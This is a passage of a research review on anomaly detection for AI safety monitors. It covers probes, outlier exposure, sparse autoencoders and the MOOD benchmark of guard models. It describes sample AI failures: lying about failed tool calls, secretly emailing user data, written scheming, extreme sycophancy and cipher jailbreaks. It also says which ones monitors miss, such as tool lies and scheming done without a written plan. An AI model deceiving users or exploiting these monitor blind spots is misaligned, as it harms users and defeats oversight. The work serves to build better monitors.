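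| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose harmful tokens score 5 and ordinary tokens score −1. In a prompt with ten of each, the average is 2, which looks suspicious. With the same ten harmful tokens and 900,000 ordinary ones, a typical length for these tests, the average is almost exactly −1. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but that wasn't enough to solve the problem.

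The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, the harmful window scores 5 however long the prompt is. But a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of windows, and any of them might score highly by chance. One of their other designs, which picks out the highest-scoring single tokens, flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

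Kramár and colleagues could also fix the attention probe by training it on long prompts, but training then took 22 times the resources. Here the builders had examples of the hazard, and the activations contained the distinguishing feature. The linear probe failed because its averaging step diluted that feature.

Other shifts remained difficult. The selected probe missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns, although its training data included artificial conversations of this kind. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. Kramár and colleagues don't claim much progress against attackers who adapt to the detector. The probe also raised false alarms on harmless questions about security, at rates of 6.7% for short prompts and 11.5% for longer conversations.

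Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either detector alone, but the error bars were wide. Google has used the findings to deploy misuse probes in its public Gemini services. The study covers only what users send, so it doesn't establish how well similar probes would detect harmful replies.

### Training on stand-ins

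Builders who have no examples of the hazard can train on other unusual data instead. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, began with image classifiers that give unfamiliar pictures a suspicious score when no class gets a high probability. They then continued training on two kinds of picture at once. The classifier still had to name the normal ones correctly, but on stand-in anomalies it had to spread its probability evenly, which means 10% for each of ten classes. In symbols, they minimized

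L_normal + λ × L_stand-in

where L_normal is the usual classification error, L_stand-in measures how far the probabilities are from even, and λ sets the balance between them.

For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues used random pictures from the web as stand-ins, after removing any that appear in CIFAR. They then tested the classifier on images from other sources, including textures and house numbers, and the false-alarm rate at 95% recall fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, with sentences from Wikipedia as stand-ins, the false-alarm rate at 90% recall fell from 42.4% to 4.9%. The method also raised the AUROC from 0.158 to 0.758 for the density models that assign higher probability to house numbers than to the pictures they were trained on.

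In Steinwart and colleagues' terms, outlier exposure replaces evenly spread imaginary hazards with a better guess at the real ones. The guess doesn't need to be close. For instance, training on natural photographs helped a classifier of house numbers detect emojis.

The choice of stand-ins still matters. Normal images with added noise didn't work, because the classifier learned to recognize only the noise. Variety helped up to a point. When Hendrycks and colleagues used 10 kinds of object from CIFAR-100 as stand-ins for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure related to AUROC and used for rare hazards, was 78.5%. It rose to 85.1% with 30 kinds and hardly improved after that. In the text experiments, editing the stand-ins to be more like the normal data improved results, because otherwise the classifier could rely on superficial differences.

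*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method works poorly when normal data are very diverse or anomalies are subtle. For example, random photographs are of little use for finding manufacturing defects. A general-purpose assistant may have both problems, since its normal traffic covers almost any subject and a false claim of success can be a single sentence.

### When known hazards hide unknown ones

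Training a detector on real examples of some hazards, rather than stand-ins, can still make it worse at finding others. In the clothing experiment, the original detector was a network trained to place pictures of tops close to a central point, and it scored each picture by its distance from that point. A second version was also trained to push known anomalies away from the point. Ye and colleagues tried shirts, sneakers and an equal mixture of the two as the known anomalies, and tested each detector on every other kind of clothing. The table gives recall with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, averaged over 100 runs.

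| Test pictures | Trained on tops only | Shirts as known anomalies | Sneakers as known anomalies | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Learning about shirts helped the detector find coats, which it had never seen, but it then missed most of the boots it had previously caught. Learning about sneakers helped it find other footwear and bags and did little harm elsewhere.

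According to Ye and colleagues, the effect depends on how closely the known anomalies resemble normal data. When the two are similar, training has to change the scores a lot to separate them, and recall can fall sharply on hazards unlike the known ones. Smaller changes are enough when the known anomalies are already quite different from normal data. The same happened in the radio recordings, where training on examples of narrowband misuse, which looked much like normal traffic, reduced recall on two kinds of wideband misuse from 99% to 38% and 50%.

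Using a mixture of known anomalies avoided most of the losses in the clothing test, but recall on trousers, which did not closely resemble either shirts or sneakers, fell from 32% to 5%. Adding more kinds of known hazard can therefore improve a detector's average result while making it much worse at catching a particular kind.

Ye and colleagues didn't test language models. If their finding applies to them, misuse detectors may be at particular risk, because requests for help with cyberattacks look much like ordinary security work. The builder could guard against this by keeping the original novelty detector and running both detectors. If each had a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, the pair would flag at most 5% of normal cases, though each would catch somewhat fewer hazards than it would at 5%.

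Newer work supports combining real examples with stand-ins. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports that, on coloured digits, a classifier trained with outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 0.98, while one trained on only some of the real kinds of anomaly reached 0.75 when tested on all of them. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) proposes adding artificial anomalies to the known ones, and finds that this can improve detection of both known and unknown kinds. A classifier trained only on normal cases and a few known hazards has no examples from the space between and beyond them, so it might treat that space as normal. Artificial anomalies fill the space with examples labelled as suspicious. Some may land among normal cases or dilute the information in the real examples, but the paper argues that the benefit outweighs these drawbacks.

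### Hazards that nobody named

A detector trained on questions about weapons has not been trained to flag an assistant's lie about a playlist. Critics of known-hazard detectors expect the most serious surprises to fall, like this lie, outside every category the builders thought of. Adding rules to a constitution helps only with hazards that somebody has already thought of.

Anthropic's experience offers some support for the objection, since its first classifiers missed two families of attack that testers discovered later. But the constitution already covered the hazard, and only the way attackers disguised it was new. Cunningham and colleagues also didn't need to train their exchange classifier on the new disguises. They extended the prompt-only classifier to cover replies as well, and the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by about half. The old classifier had apparently learned enough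 about the hazard but received too little of the conversation.

Defenders of this approach reply that a detector trained on a broad range of harms can learn what those harms have in common, and so recognize a harm that nobody listed. A guard model built from a language model also starts with broad general knowledge. Kramár and colleagues think language models cope better with unfamiliar data because they are so general. They conclude that their probes need both a suitable design and diverse training data to generalize broadly. Their selected probe saw no jailbreaks in training, yet missed only 2.4% of prompts that used existing jailbreaks.

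That result still concerns a new form of a named hazard, because all those prompts asked for help with a cyberattack. To test whether a guard model has learned a general notion of harm, researchers have to leave an entire kind of hazard out of its training data, as Feng and colleagues did, and see whether the model, trained on many other kinds, flags it.

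## Does a richer representation remove the need to choose features?

A detector can catch a hazard that nobody specified in advance if the hazard differs from normal cases in a property the detector measures, and a large neural network's activations record many properties. If they recorded every property that could matter, builders could fit a novelty detector to all of them and would not have to choose which ones to monitor.

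Progress on images made this hope look realistic. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) reports that the best AUROC on a common CIFAR-10 test rose from about 0.65 to nearly 0.99 in five years, mostly because builders began to use representations from large pretrained networks. The approach has also worked on proteins. A detector fitted to human proteins, using a network trained on a vast collection of proteins, picked out virus proteins with an AUROC of 0.987.

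Hoshen still doubts that larger networks will be enough. He imagines a detector that has learned from photographs of ordinary birds and must flag birds with very long beaks. A representation that covers species, pose, background and many other things will probably include beak length. But every bird is a little unusual in some of those ways, and together these small differences can outweigh the long beak.

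### How irrelevant features hide a hazard

In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) turn this argument into a theorem. Suppose a detector measures d features. In normal cases, each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. Hazards look the same except that one feature is shifted by Δ. The detector flags cases with a low density, which here means a large total distance from the average:

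‖x‖² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²

For a normal case, each squared feature has an average of 1 and a variance of 2, so the total has an average of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). The shift raises the average by Δ² however many features there are. But the normal spread grows with d, so the same increase becomes harder to notice. If the threshold is y of these standard deviations above the normal average, then for large d

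recall ≈ false-alarm rate + φ(y) × Δ² / √(2d)

where φ(y) is the height of the standard bell curve at y. The advantage over random flagging therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

Anyone watching the right feature would notice a shift of 6 standard deviations at once. The shift adds 36 to the average score. With 100 features, the score's normal spread is about 14, and recall at a 5% false-alarm rate is 73%, calculated exactly from the noncentral chi-square distribution. With 10,000 features, the spread is 141 and recall is only 8%.

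The experiments with Alice and Bob fit this pattern. Detectors in those experiments failed when the squared distance between the two averages was less than 1% of the total variance in the activations. In the example with 10,000 features, the squared distance is about 0.4% of the total variance.

Reiss and colleagues found a similar effect in a small set of medical records with eight attributes per patient, including glucose level, insulin and age. They fitted a nearest-neighbour detector to healthy patients and tested whether it flagged people with diabetes. The AUROC rose as they added the four most relevant attributes and fell with each additional one. An operator with only healthy patients' records would not have known when to stop adding attributes.

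Reiss and colleagues conclude that no detector can catch all types of anomaly without assuming something about them. Hoshen makes the stronger argument that a successful detector must use the smallest set of features that includes the anomalous one. He infers that no single representation can suit every task.

### Testing each feature separately

The theorem applies to detectors that add up the deviations in all the features. A detector could instead test each feature separately and flag a case if any one is extreme enough. With 10,000 tests, some feature of a normal case will nearly always look unusual, so to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the builder can allow each test a rate of only about 0.05/10,000, or five in a million. A feature then has to be at least 4.56 standard deviations from its average to raise an alarm.

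A feature shifted by 6 standard deviations exceeds that limit about 92.5% of the time. Another feature occasionally triggers the alarm by chance, which brings recall to about 93%.

| Number of features | Recall with total distance | Recall with separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 97.6% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 93% |

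Separate tests lose recall slowly as features are added because their limit rises very slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of d. Even with a million features, recall would be about 72%. Total distance would need a shift of about 21 standard deviations to reach 93% recall with 10,000 features.

The builder of this detector doesn't need to know which feature will shift, or to leave any features out. Hoshen's principle is therefore too strong, at least in the setting of the theorem. A representation can contain thousands of irrelevant features and still be useful if the detector combines the features in the right way.

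Separate tests rely on the hazard showing up strongly in a single feature. Suppose a shift of the same overall size is spread evenly over all 10,000 features, moving each by 0.06 standard deviations. Total distance still catches 8% of hazards, but separate tests catch only about 5%, no more than random flagging would. A detector that used the average of all the features would catch over 99.9%, because that average shifts by 6 of its own standard deviations.

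Reiss and colleagues point out that rotating the axes can turn any shift into a shift of the first feature. Rotation doesn't change total distance, but if a detector tests each feature separately, whether it works depends on the choice of axes.

The agent session with many errors and few admissions is a two-feature example of this. Neither count was unusual alone, so testing each separately would miss the session. If the operator had recorded the difference between the two standardized counts, it would have been 6.7 standard deviations from its average. A test of that number alone would then catch the session, even among thousands of irrelevant features. But to record the difference, the operator would have had to suspect that errors and admissions were related.

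Hazards can also fall between these extremes. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study the statistical version of this problem, in which a small and unknown share of many measurements carries a weak signal. Their method counts how many features look unusual at a given level α and compares the count with what chance would produce. It does this for a range of levels and keeps the largest excess:

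HC = max over α of √d × (share of features significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Suppose a hazard shifts 30 of 10,000 features by 2.5 standard deviations each. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test of total distance catches about 37% of such hazards, and a test for any single extreme feature catches about 48%. Counting extreme features catches about 58%, if the detector flags cases with at least 16 features more than 3.29 standard deviations from average, where chance would produce ten. Higher criticism removes the need to choose the 3.29 cut-off, but it loses some sensitivity by trying many cut-offs. It also still requires features in which the hazard is concentrated.

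### Information that the detector does not use

Neural networks don't have independent, equally important features, so Reiss and colleagues also tested representations of real and computer-generated images. In one set of tests, they treated images with one value of an attribute, such as one facial expression, as normal and images with any other value as anomalous. They trained a nearest-neighbour detector on normal images alone, then trained a linear probe on the same representation with labelled anomalies. If the probe succeeds where the detector fails, the representation contains the distinguishing feature but the detector gives it too little weight.

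The table shows the AUROC for DINO, a network pretrained on unlabelled images.

| Images | Attribute that made them anomalous | Nearest neighbour | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D (computer models of cars) | Elevation of the view | 0.774 | 0.837 |
| Cars3D | Direction of the view | 0.911 | 0.973 |
| Cars3D | Model of car | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| RaFD (posed faces) | Angle of the head | 0.999 | 1.000 |
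| RaFD | Identity | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| RaFD | Expression | 0.600 | 0.892 |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | Hair colour | 0.585 | 0.871 |
| CelebA | Hair style | 0.553 | 0.846 |
| CelebA | Beard style | 0.606 | 0.942 |

The nearest-neighbour detector almost always detected a different person or a different car, but it did little better than chance on hair and beards. The probe shows that DINO's activations contain much of the information the detector missed. A builder who tested the detector only on new objects or new people would not have found its weakness on hair and beards.

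The results support the claim that having a feature in the representation isn't enough. They are weaker evidence that the number of features is the cause, since a nearest-neighbour distance also gives more weight to features that vary a lot. If identity changes the activations much more than a smile does, it could hide the smile even in a small representation. Reiss and colleagues also didn't try separate tests, which might have narrowed the gap.

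In a second set of tests, they reversed the arrangement, so that one value was anomalous and all the others were normal. They also guided one detector by first training its network to classify the normal images by the relevant attribute, still without using any anomalies. Compared with the same type of network without guidance, this raised AUROC from 0.547 to 0.708 on facial expressions and from 0.879 to 0.968 on car models.

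Guidance towards the wrong attribute could be worse than none. Training the network to classify the direction of the view lowered the AUROC on car models to 0.671. Training it on the angle of the head lowered the AUROC on identity from 0.975 to 0.728. The exception was CelebA, where the wrong guidance gave a slightly better average than no guidance, though both were close to chance.

### The right features for one hazard are wrong for another

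*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives two reasons why a rich representation can fail. The first is that it may not contain the distinguishing feature. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, and its activations for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

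To measure this problem in larger networks, Li and colleagues used four image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each one, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish normal from unfamiliar images by their activations, then tested it on new images from the same sources. They treat its error on the new images as the minimum for any detector that uses those activations. It is the minimum only for linear classifiers, because a more flexible one might find differences that a linear one misses.

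The second reason is that irrelevant features can obscure the relevant ones. Li and colleagues pooled the normal and unfamiliar activations and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they varied most. They then calculated the Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For two of the four networks, both vision transformers, it removed nearly all the error that a better detector could have avoided.

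An operator with only normal data couldn't have made this selection, because it used the unfamiliar images themselves. The selection also didn't help detect other hazards. In one of the vision transformers, the 32 directions that improved detection of objects outside ImageNet's categories made detection of textures and of plant and animal species much worse. Choosing features for one known hazard could therefore weaken the detector against others, much as training on shirts made the clothing detector miss boots.

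Describing normal data more accurately doesn't solve this either. Li and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the measured variances and correlations with an equal spread in every direction. The fit to normal data got worse, but detection steadily improved. They give a simpler example with one feature, where normal cases average 0, hazards average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Under the true density of normal cases, −2 is as suspicious as 2. A badly wrong model that puts the normal average far below zero would rank higher values as more suspicious, which is the right order for these hazards. Only someone who knew the hazards were on the high side could choose that model deliberately.

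### Uncertainty, scale and stand-ins

A classifier's uncertainty reduces all the features to one number, but it can be high for familiar inputs too. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so several labels could be right. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to distinguish such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 image classifiers, thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

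They found the same weakness in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The threshold that passed 95% of normal examples also passed more than 92% of examples from each of two other collections. One of these, SNLI, uses the same task, so many of the confident answers may have been correct. The detector failed to recognize new sources, but it did not necessarily miss a hazard.

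Some researchers detect anomalies by measuring how much plausible versions of a model disagree. With little training data, many versions fit about equally well and can disagree widely on unfamiliar inputs. As the normal data grow, the plausible versions become more alike and disagree less, even on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues confirmed this with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, which got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they added normal data.

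Li and colleagues accept that larger networks and more varied training data generally improve detection, because the network learns more features that might turn out to matter. But the improvement was very slow on the hardest test, which contained objects resembling those in ImageNet. The largest network they tried was a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data. Even with its activations, a linear classifier with access to both normal and anomalous images had an AUROC below 0.95, and the best practical detector scored well below that. Selecting the relevant directions closed much of the gap between the two, so irrelevant features were still a problem at that scale.

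Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on stand-in anomalies, avoids this difficulty in principle because the classifier can learn to ignore irrelevant features. In Li and colleagues' tests, it improved detection of most unfamiliar kinds of object, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from natural photographs. It also reduced classification accuracy by more than 10% when familiar objects appeared in an altered form. Many operators would prefer a system that classifies such images correctly to one that gives them low confidence.

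Adding a separate "unfamiliar" class had similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unfamiliar class. The classifier then recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which were closer to porcupines than to cups.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of features

Separate tests would be much more useful if somebody could split a network's activations into features that each stand for one thing. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations x of the first from a long list of numbers, called latents:

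x ≈ b + h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_p w_p

Here b is a fixed starting point, each w is a direction in the activations, and each h is the strength of one latent. In the most common recent design, only the k strongest latents can be nonzero for a given input. This encourages each latent to represent something recognizable, such as white and brown dogs or spiders on a web. If a hazard strongly changed only a few latents, the builder could test each latent separately without knowing in advance which ones would change.

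Recent tests on images are encouraging but mixed. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a vision transformer's summary of each image. The latents most active for one ImageNet class hardly overlapped with those for another. Unfamiliar images activated many of the same latents as the class they resembled, but more weakly and less selectively. The paper's detector compares the pattern of an image's strongest class latents with the usual pattern for its predicted class. At the threshold that passed 95% of normal images, 41.0% of unfamiliar ones also passed, compared with 43.4% for the best existing detector. But the new detector's AUROC was slightly lower (0.873 against 0.876), and with another type of network it did worse than the existing one on both measures.

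Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used latents from several layers. With a vision transformer, their average AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of image was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best alternative. With an older type of network, the scores were 0.896 and 0.893. Some of the gain came from using more layers, since a nearest-neighbour detector on ordinary activations also improved when given more layers. The best layer depended on the hazard, with earlier layers better for textures and the last layer better for objects that resembled the normal ones. Averaging all the layers worked well, and Karmacharya and colleagues note that favouring some layers would require expertise or examples from the test data.

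Both detectors compare whole patterns of latents rather than testing each latent separately. Separate tests would need some care because latents don't follow bell curves. The autoencoder that Oh and colleagues trained has 7,680 latents, with 128 active per image, so an average latent is active on one image in sixty. If that latent always had the same strength when active, each activation would be 7.7 standard deviations above its average. Normal images would contain many such values, so a shift of 6 standard deviations would not indicate an anomaly.

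A builder could instead judge each latent by how often normal images activate it as strongly as the image being tested. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% across 7,680 latents, each latent's threshold would have to be one that only about one normal image in 150,000 exceeds. About eight of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would exceed each threshold, which is few to estimate it from.

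*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether the choice of latents matters. On average, two images of the same class share only about 9% of the latents active in either, so Shin and Kim fixed a set of 16 for each class, choosing those most active on its normal images. They calculated a Mahalanobis distance using only the directions of those latents and added it, at half weight, to the score of an existing detector. This improved detection of unfamiliar objects that resembled normal ones for all 18 detectors they tried, on all seven networks. Choosing the 16 latents at random produced essentially no gain.

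Shin and Kim successfully selected features without examples of the hazard, using only normal images and their class labels. But the selection still assumes that the hazard resembles a known class and differs in the features typical of that class. The added score helped less on images unlike any class, and sometimes slightly worsened detection. For one of the strongest detectors on a vision transformer, the AUROC rose from 0.799 to 0.811 on similar objects but fell from 0.933 to 0.923 on dissimilar ones.

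The latents also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Shin and Kim cite evidence that retraining it from a different random start often yields substantially different latents. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that many latents never become active. With the same settings, the share was near zero for GPT-2 and over 70% for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

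For new hazards, the training data may matter most. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that a sparse autoencoder will have no latent for a backdoor unless a sizeable fraction of its training data activated the backdoor. Similarly, nothing in the training of an autoencoder that saw only normal operation would lead it to form a separate latent for an unseen hazard. The hazard might still produce an odd combination of existing latents or a large reconstruction error, but the builder couldn't count on one clear signal.

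Work on language models has often used knowledge of the hazard to choose among the latents. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs a clean model and a backdoored model on the same triggered prompts and keeps the latents that differ most between them. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, take each latent's strongest activation across a text and use labelled examples to train a linear probe on these values. Both methods need examples of the hazard to determine which latents to watch.

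## Which detectors catch language-model failures absent from training?

The image tests show how a detector can miss a feature its representation contains. The operator of a language model also wants to know whether a monitor will catch a kind of misbehaviour its builders never considered. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark to test this, called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). It compares guard models with and without novelty detectors on seven kinds of failure absent from training.

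Existing products are hard to test on failures absent from their training. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that a commercial detector, given one generic question, ranked most failures well across 44 alignment benchmarks. But those benchmarks are public, and the detector may have been trained on similar cases. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a restricted set of conversations. They add that a benchmark of new failures for commercial guard models would soon be out of date, because developers would train their next models on those failures.

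### How MOOD keeps failures out of training

The guard models' training set has 85,164 conversations, with requests taken from hh-rlhf. One language model wrote replies with a set level of harmful intent, and another scored how harmful each reply was. Feng and colleagues used these scores to label the conversations safe or unsafe. The guard models were trained on both safe and unsafe conversations, while the novelty detectors were fitted only to safe ones.

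| Held-out failure | One example from MOOD |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A question about sabotaging an aircraft's navigation, with every letter shifted 13 places |
| Tool-call deception | The assistant announces a playlist that the tool failed to create |
| Hidden tool use | While checking whether 17 is prime, the assistant secretly emails the user's data |
| Insecure code | A database command that an attacker could hijack |
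| Scheming | Private notes plan to steer an angry driver into danger |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant admires a user who claims to have killed 13 people |
| Controlling | The assistant coaches a user to lie and make a scene in a shop |

The first four sets contain unfamiliar requests, and the last three pair familiar requests with unfamiliar replies.

To check whether the failures appeared in the training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of it for each failure's defining property. The model found matches in less than 1% of the guard models' conversations for four of the failures, 1.4% for tool-call deception, 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling replies. They attributed most of the matches to the model's errors. But controlling replies are a form of harmful advice, much like the unsafe replies in training, so they are probably the least novel of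 the seven failures.

The threshold lets each monitor flag 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22. To combine a guard model with a novelty detector, Feng and colleagues use

S = S_guard + λ × S_novelty

where λ sets how much the novelty score counts. Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, and a guard model's raw scores are much smaller. Take a harmless but slightly odd conversation with a guard score of −5 and a distance of 75, a familiar hazard with 3 and 60, and a new failure with −4 and 95. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 2.5, 9 and 5.5, so a threshold of 3 catches both hazards and passes the harmless case. With λ at 1, they are 70, 63 and 91, and any threshold that passes the harmless case misses the familiar hazard.

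Feng and colleagues choose the largest λ that does not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. To do this, they need labelled examples of familiar hazards but no examples of the held-out failures.

### What the monitors caught

The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
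|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Tool-call deception | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
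| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both novelty scores, but these include the familiar unsafe conversations. On the held-out failures alone, the novelty scores added about eight points. This supports novelty detection, since the builders had no examples of these failures to train on. But over two thirds of the gain came from jailbreaks and scheming, which are unusually visible in MOOD. Many of the jailbreaks use codes or odd formats, and the scheming replies include the assistant's written plan to do harm. A model that schemed without writing down its plan would be harder to catch.

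A monitor that flagged conversations at random would catch 1% of each type of failure. The guard model and the monitor with both novelty scores each caught less than that on tool-call deception and insecure code. Both scored these conversations as at least as safe as ordinary ones. This is the benchmark's most useful result for critics who say that every detector assumes something about the hazard.

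The size of the gain also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the published average only from 33.7% to 34.9%, while at 2% it raised the average from 44.1% to 56.3%. These figures are rough because few safe conversations determine each threshold. The paper also gives two different averages, 43.1% and 44.8%, for the same monitor at 1%.

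Feng and colleagues also trained five guard models and used the highest score among them, hoping the models would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. The models mostly agreed, and the published average fell to 37.1%.

Another approach used a language model with no special safety training to score how well each conversation complied with a written constitution. Its detection rate averaged only 18.2%, because it sometimes gave safe conversations low scores, which forced the threshold to be very strict. It caught nothing with the five other base models tested. However, the Gemma 9B version flagged 14.7% of hidden tool use, more than any other monitor based on that model. A description of good conduct may therefore help detect failures that look routine, if the scoring can be made more reliable.

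### Why lies about tools look ordinary

In one MOOD conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. The mistake is obvious to a reader, but few of the tokens are improbable. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average surprise (−log probability) of 2. If ten tokens in a 400-token conversation have a surprise of 8, the average rises only to 2.15. Flattery affects far more of the text, and if 100 of 150 tokens have a surprise of 4, the average rises to 3.3.

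Averaging explains why perplexity gives a weak signal here, but not why recall fell to 0.1% when Feng and colleagues added perplexity. A likely reason is that function calls follow rigid formats, which a language model predicts easily. A conversation full of function calls could have a lower perplexity than ordinary chat, much as a model assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs it had trained on.

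The Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness. Feng and colleagues suggest that a network can discard distinctions it didn't need in training, as the classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks did with the difference between dogs and cats. Similarly, a guard model trained to separate harmful advice from harmless chat may not record whether a reply agrees with a tool's output.

In a plot of activations from the largest Qwen guard model, which has 32 billion parameters, conversations with tools and insecure code lay far from the line on which familiar conversations fell. Feng and colleagues report that these sets benefited most from the distance score, measured in relative terms. Recall on insecure code rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, which counts as an infinite improvement because it started at zero. Jailbreaks gained the most in percentage points, rising from 32.0% to 54.2%. A difference that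 shows up in a plot of two directions can still be too small to stand out among thousands of features.

Most of the gain from the distance score also depended on known hazards. With activations from the original Gemma model, the score raised the published average from 38.8% to between 39.3% and 40.0%, depending on how Feng and colleagues combined the tokens. It reached 44.8% only with last-token activations from the guard model, which had been trained on unsafe examples. An operator with only normal data could not have trained that model. Feng and colleagues did not tune λ on the held-out failures, but they compared activation sources on those failures, so 44.8% may be slightly optimistic.

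MOOD tests simple detectors, chosen because they would need little compute in production. More sensitive detectors might do better. MOOD also doesn't test mechanistic anomaly detection, because its monitors read finished transcripts. Their activations reflect how a guard model processed the conversation, not how the assistant came to lie.

### Larger models and more varied training

Feng and colleagues repeated the tests with three sizes of Qwen2.5 and three of Gemma 2. These are their published averages, which include the familiar unsafe conversations.

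| Base model | Parameters | Guard model | With both novelty scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 36.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 40.4% | 40.8% |

The smallest Qwen monitor with novelty scores slightly outperformed a guard model about 20 times its size. Feng and colleagues expect much larger models to do better still, but the two novelty scores together added almost nothing to the largest Gemma model, which has 27 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that this model needed different training settings. Every guard model, regardless of size, caught 0.0% of the insecure code.

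Builders of known-hazard detectors could object that real guard models train on many more kinds of failure than MOOD allows. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained seven new guard models, each with one of the held-out failures added to its training data. For each failure, they counted the conversations flagged by at least one of the six models not trained on that failure, which they call the "union". They then trained an "all-but-one" model on six of the failures and tested it on the seventh.

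Both measures are higher if two failures happen to be similar, but only the all-but-one model can learn something general from many kinds of harm at once. Its advantage over the union should therefore show the effect of variety. The results for Gemma 2 9B are below, with the earlier monitor for comparison.

| Held-out failure | Union | All-but-one | Original guard model with both novelty scores |
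|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% | 70.0% |
| Tool-call deception | 28.4% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 23.5% | 40.7% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 58.8% | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 90.7% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Average | 47.0% | 51.8% | 39.2% |

Varied training data helped a lot with scheming and hidden tool use but made little difference or slightly hurt performance elsewhere. Results also differed between base models. With the largest Qwen model, recall on tool-call deception was 27.8% for the union and 7.3% for the all-but-one model. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied training data alone.

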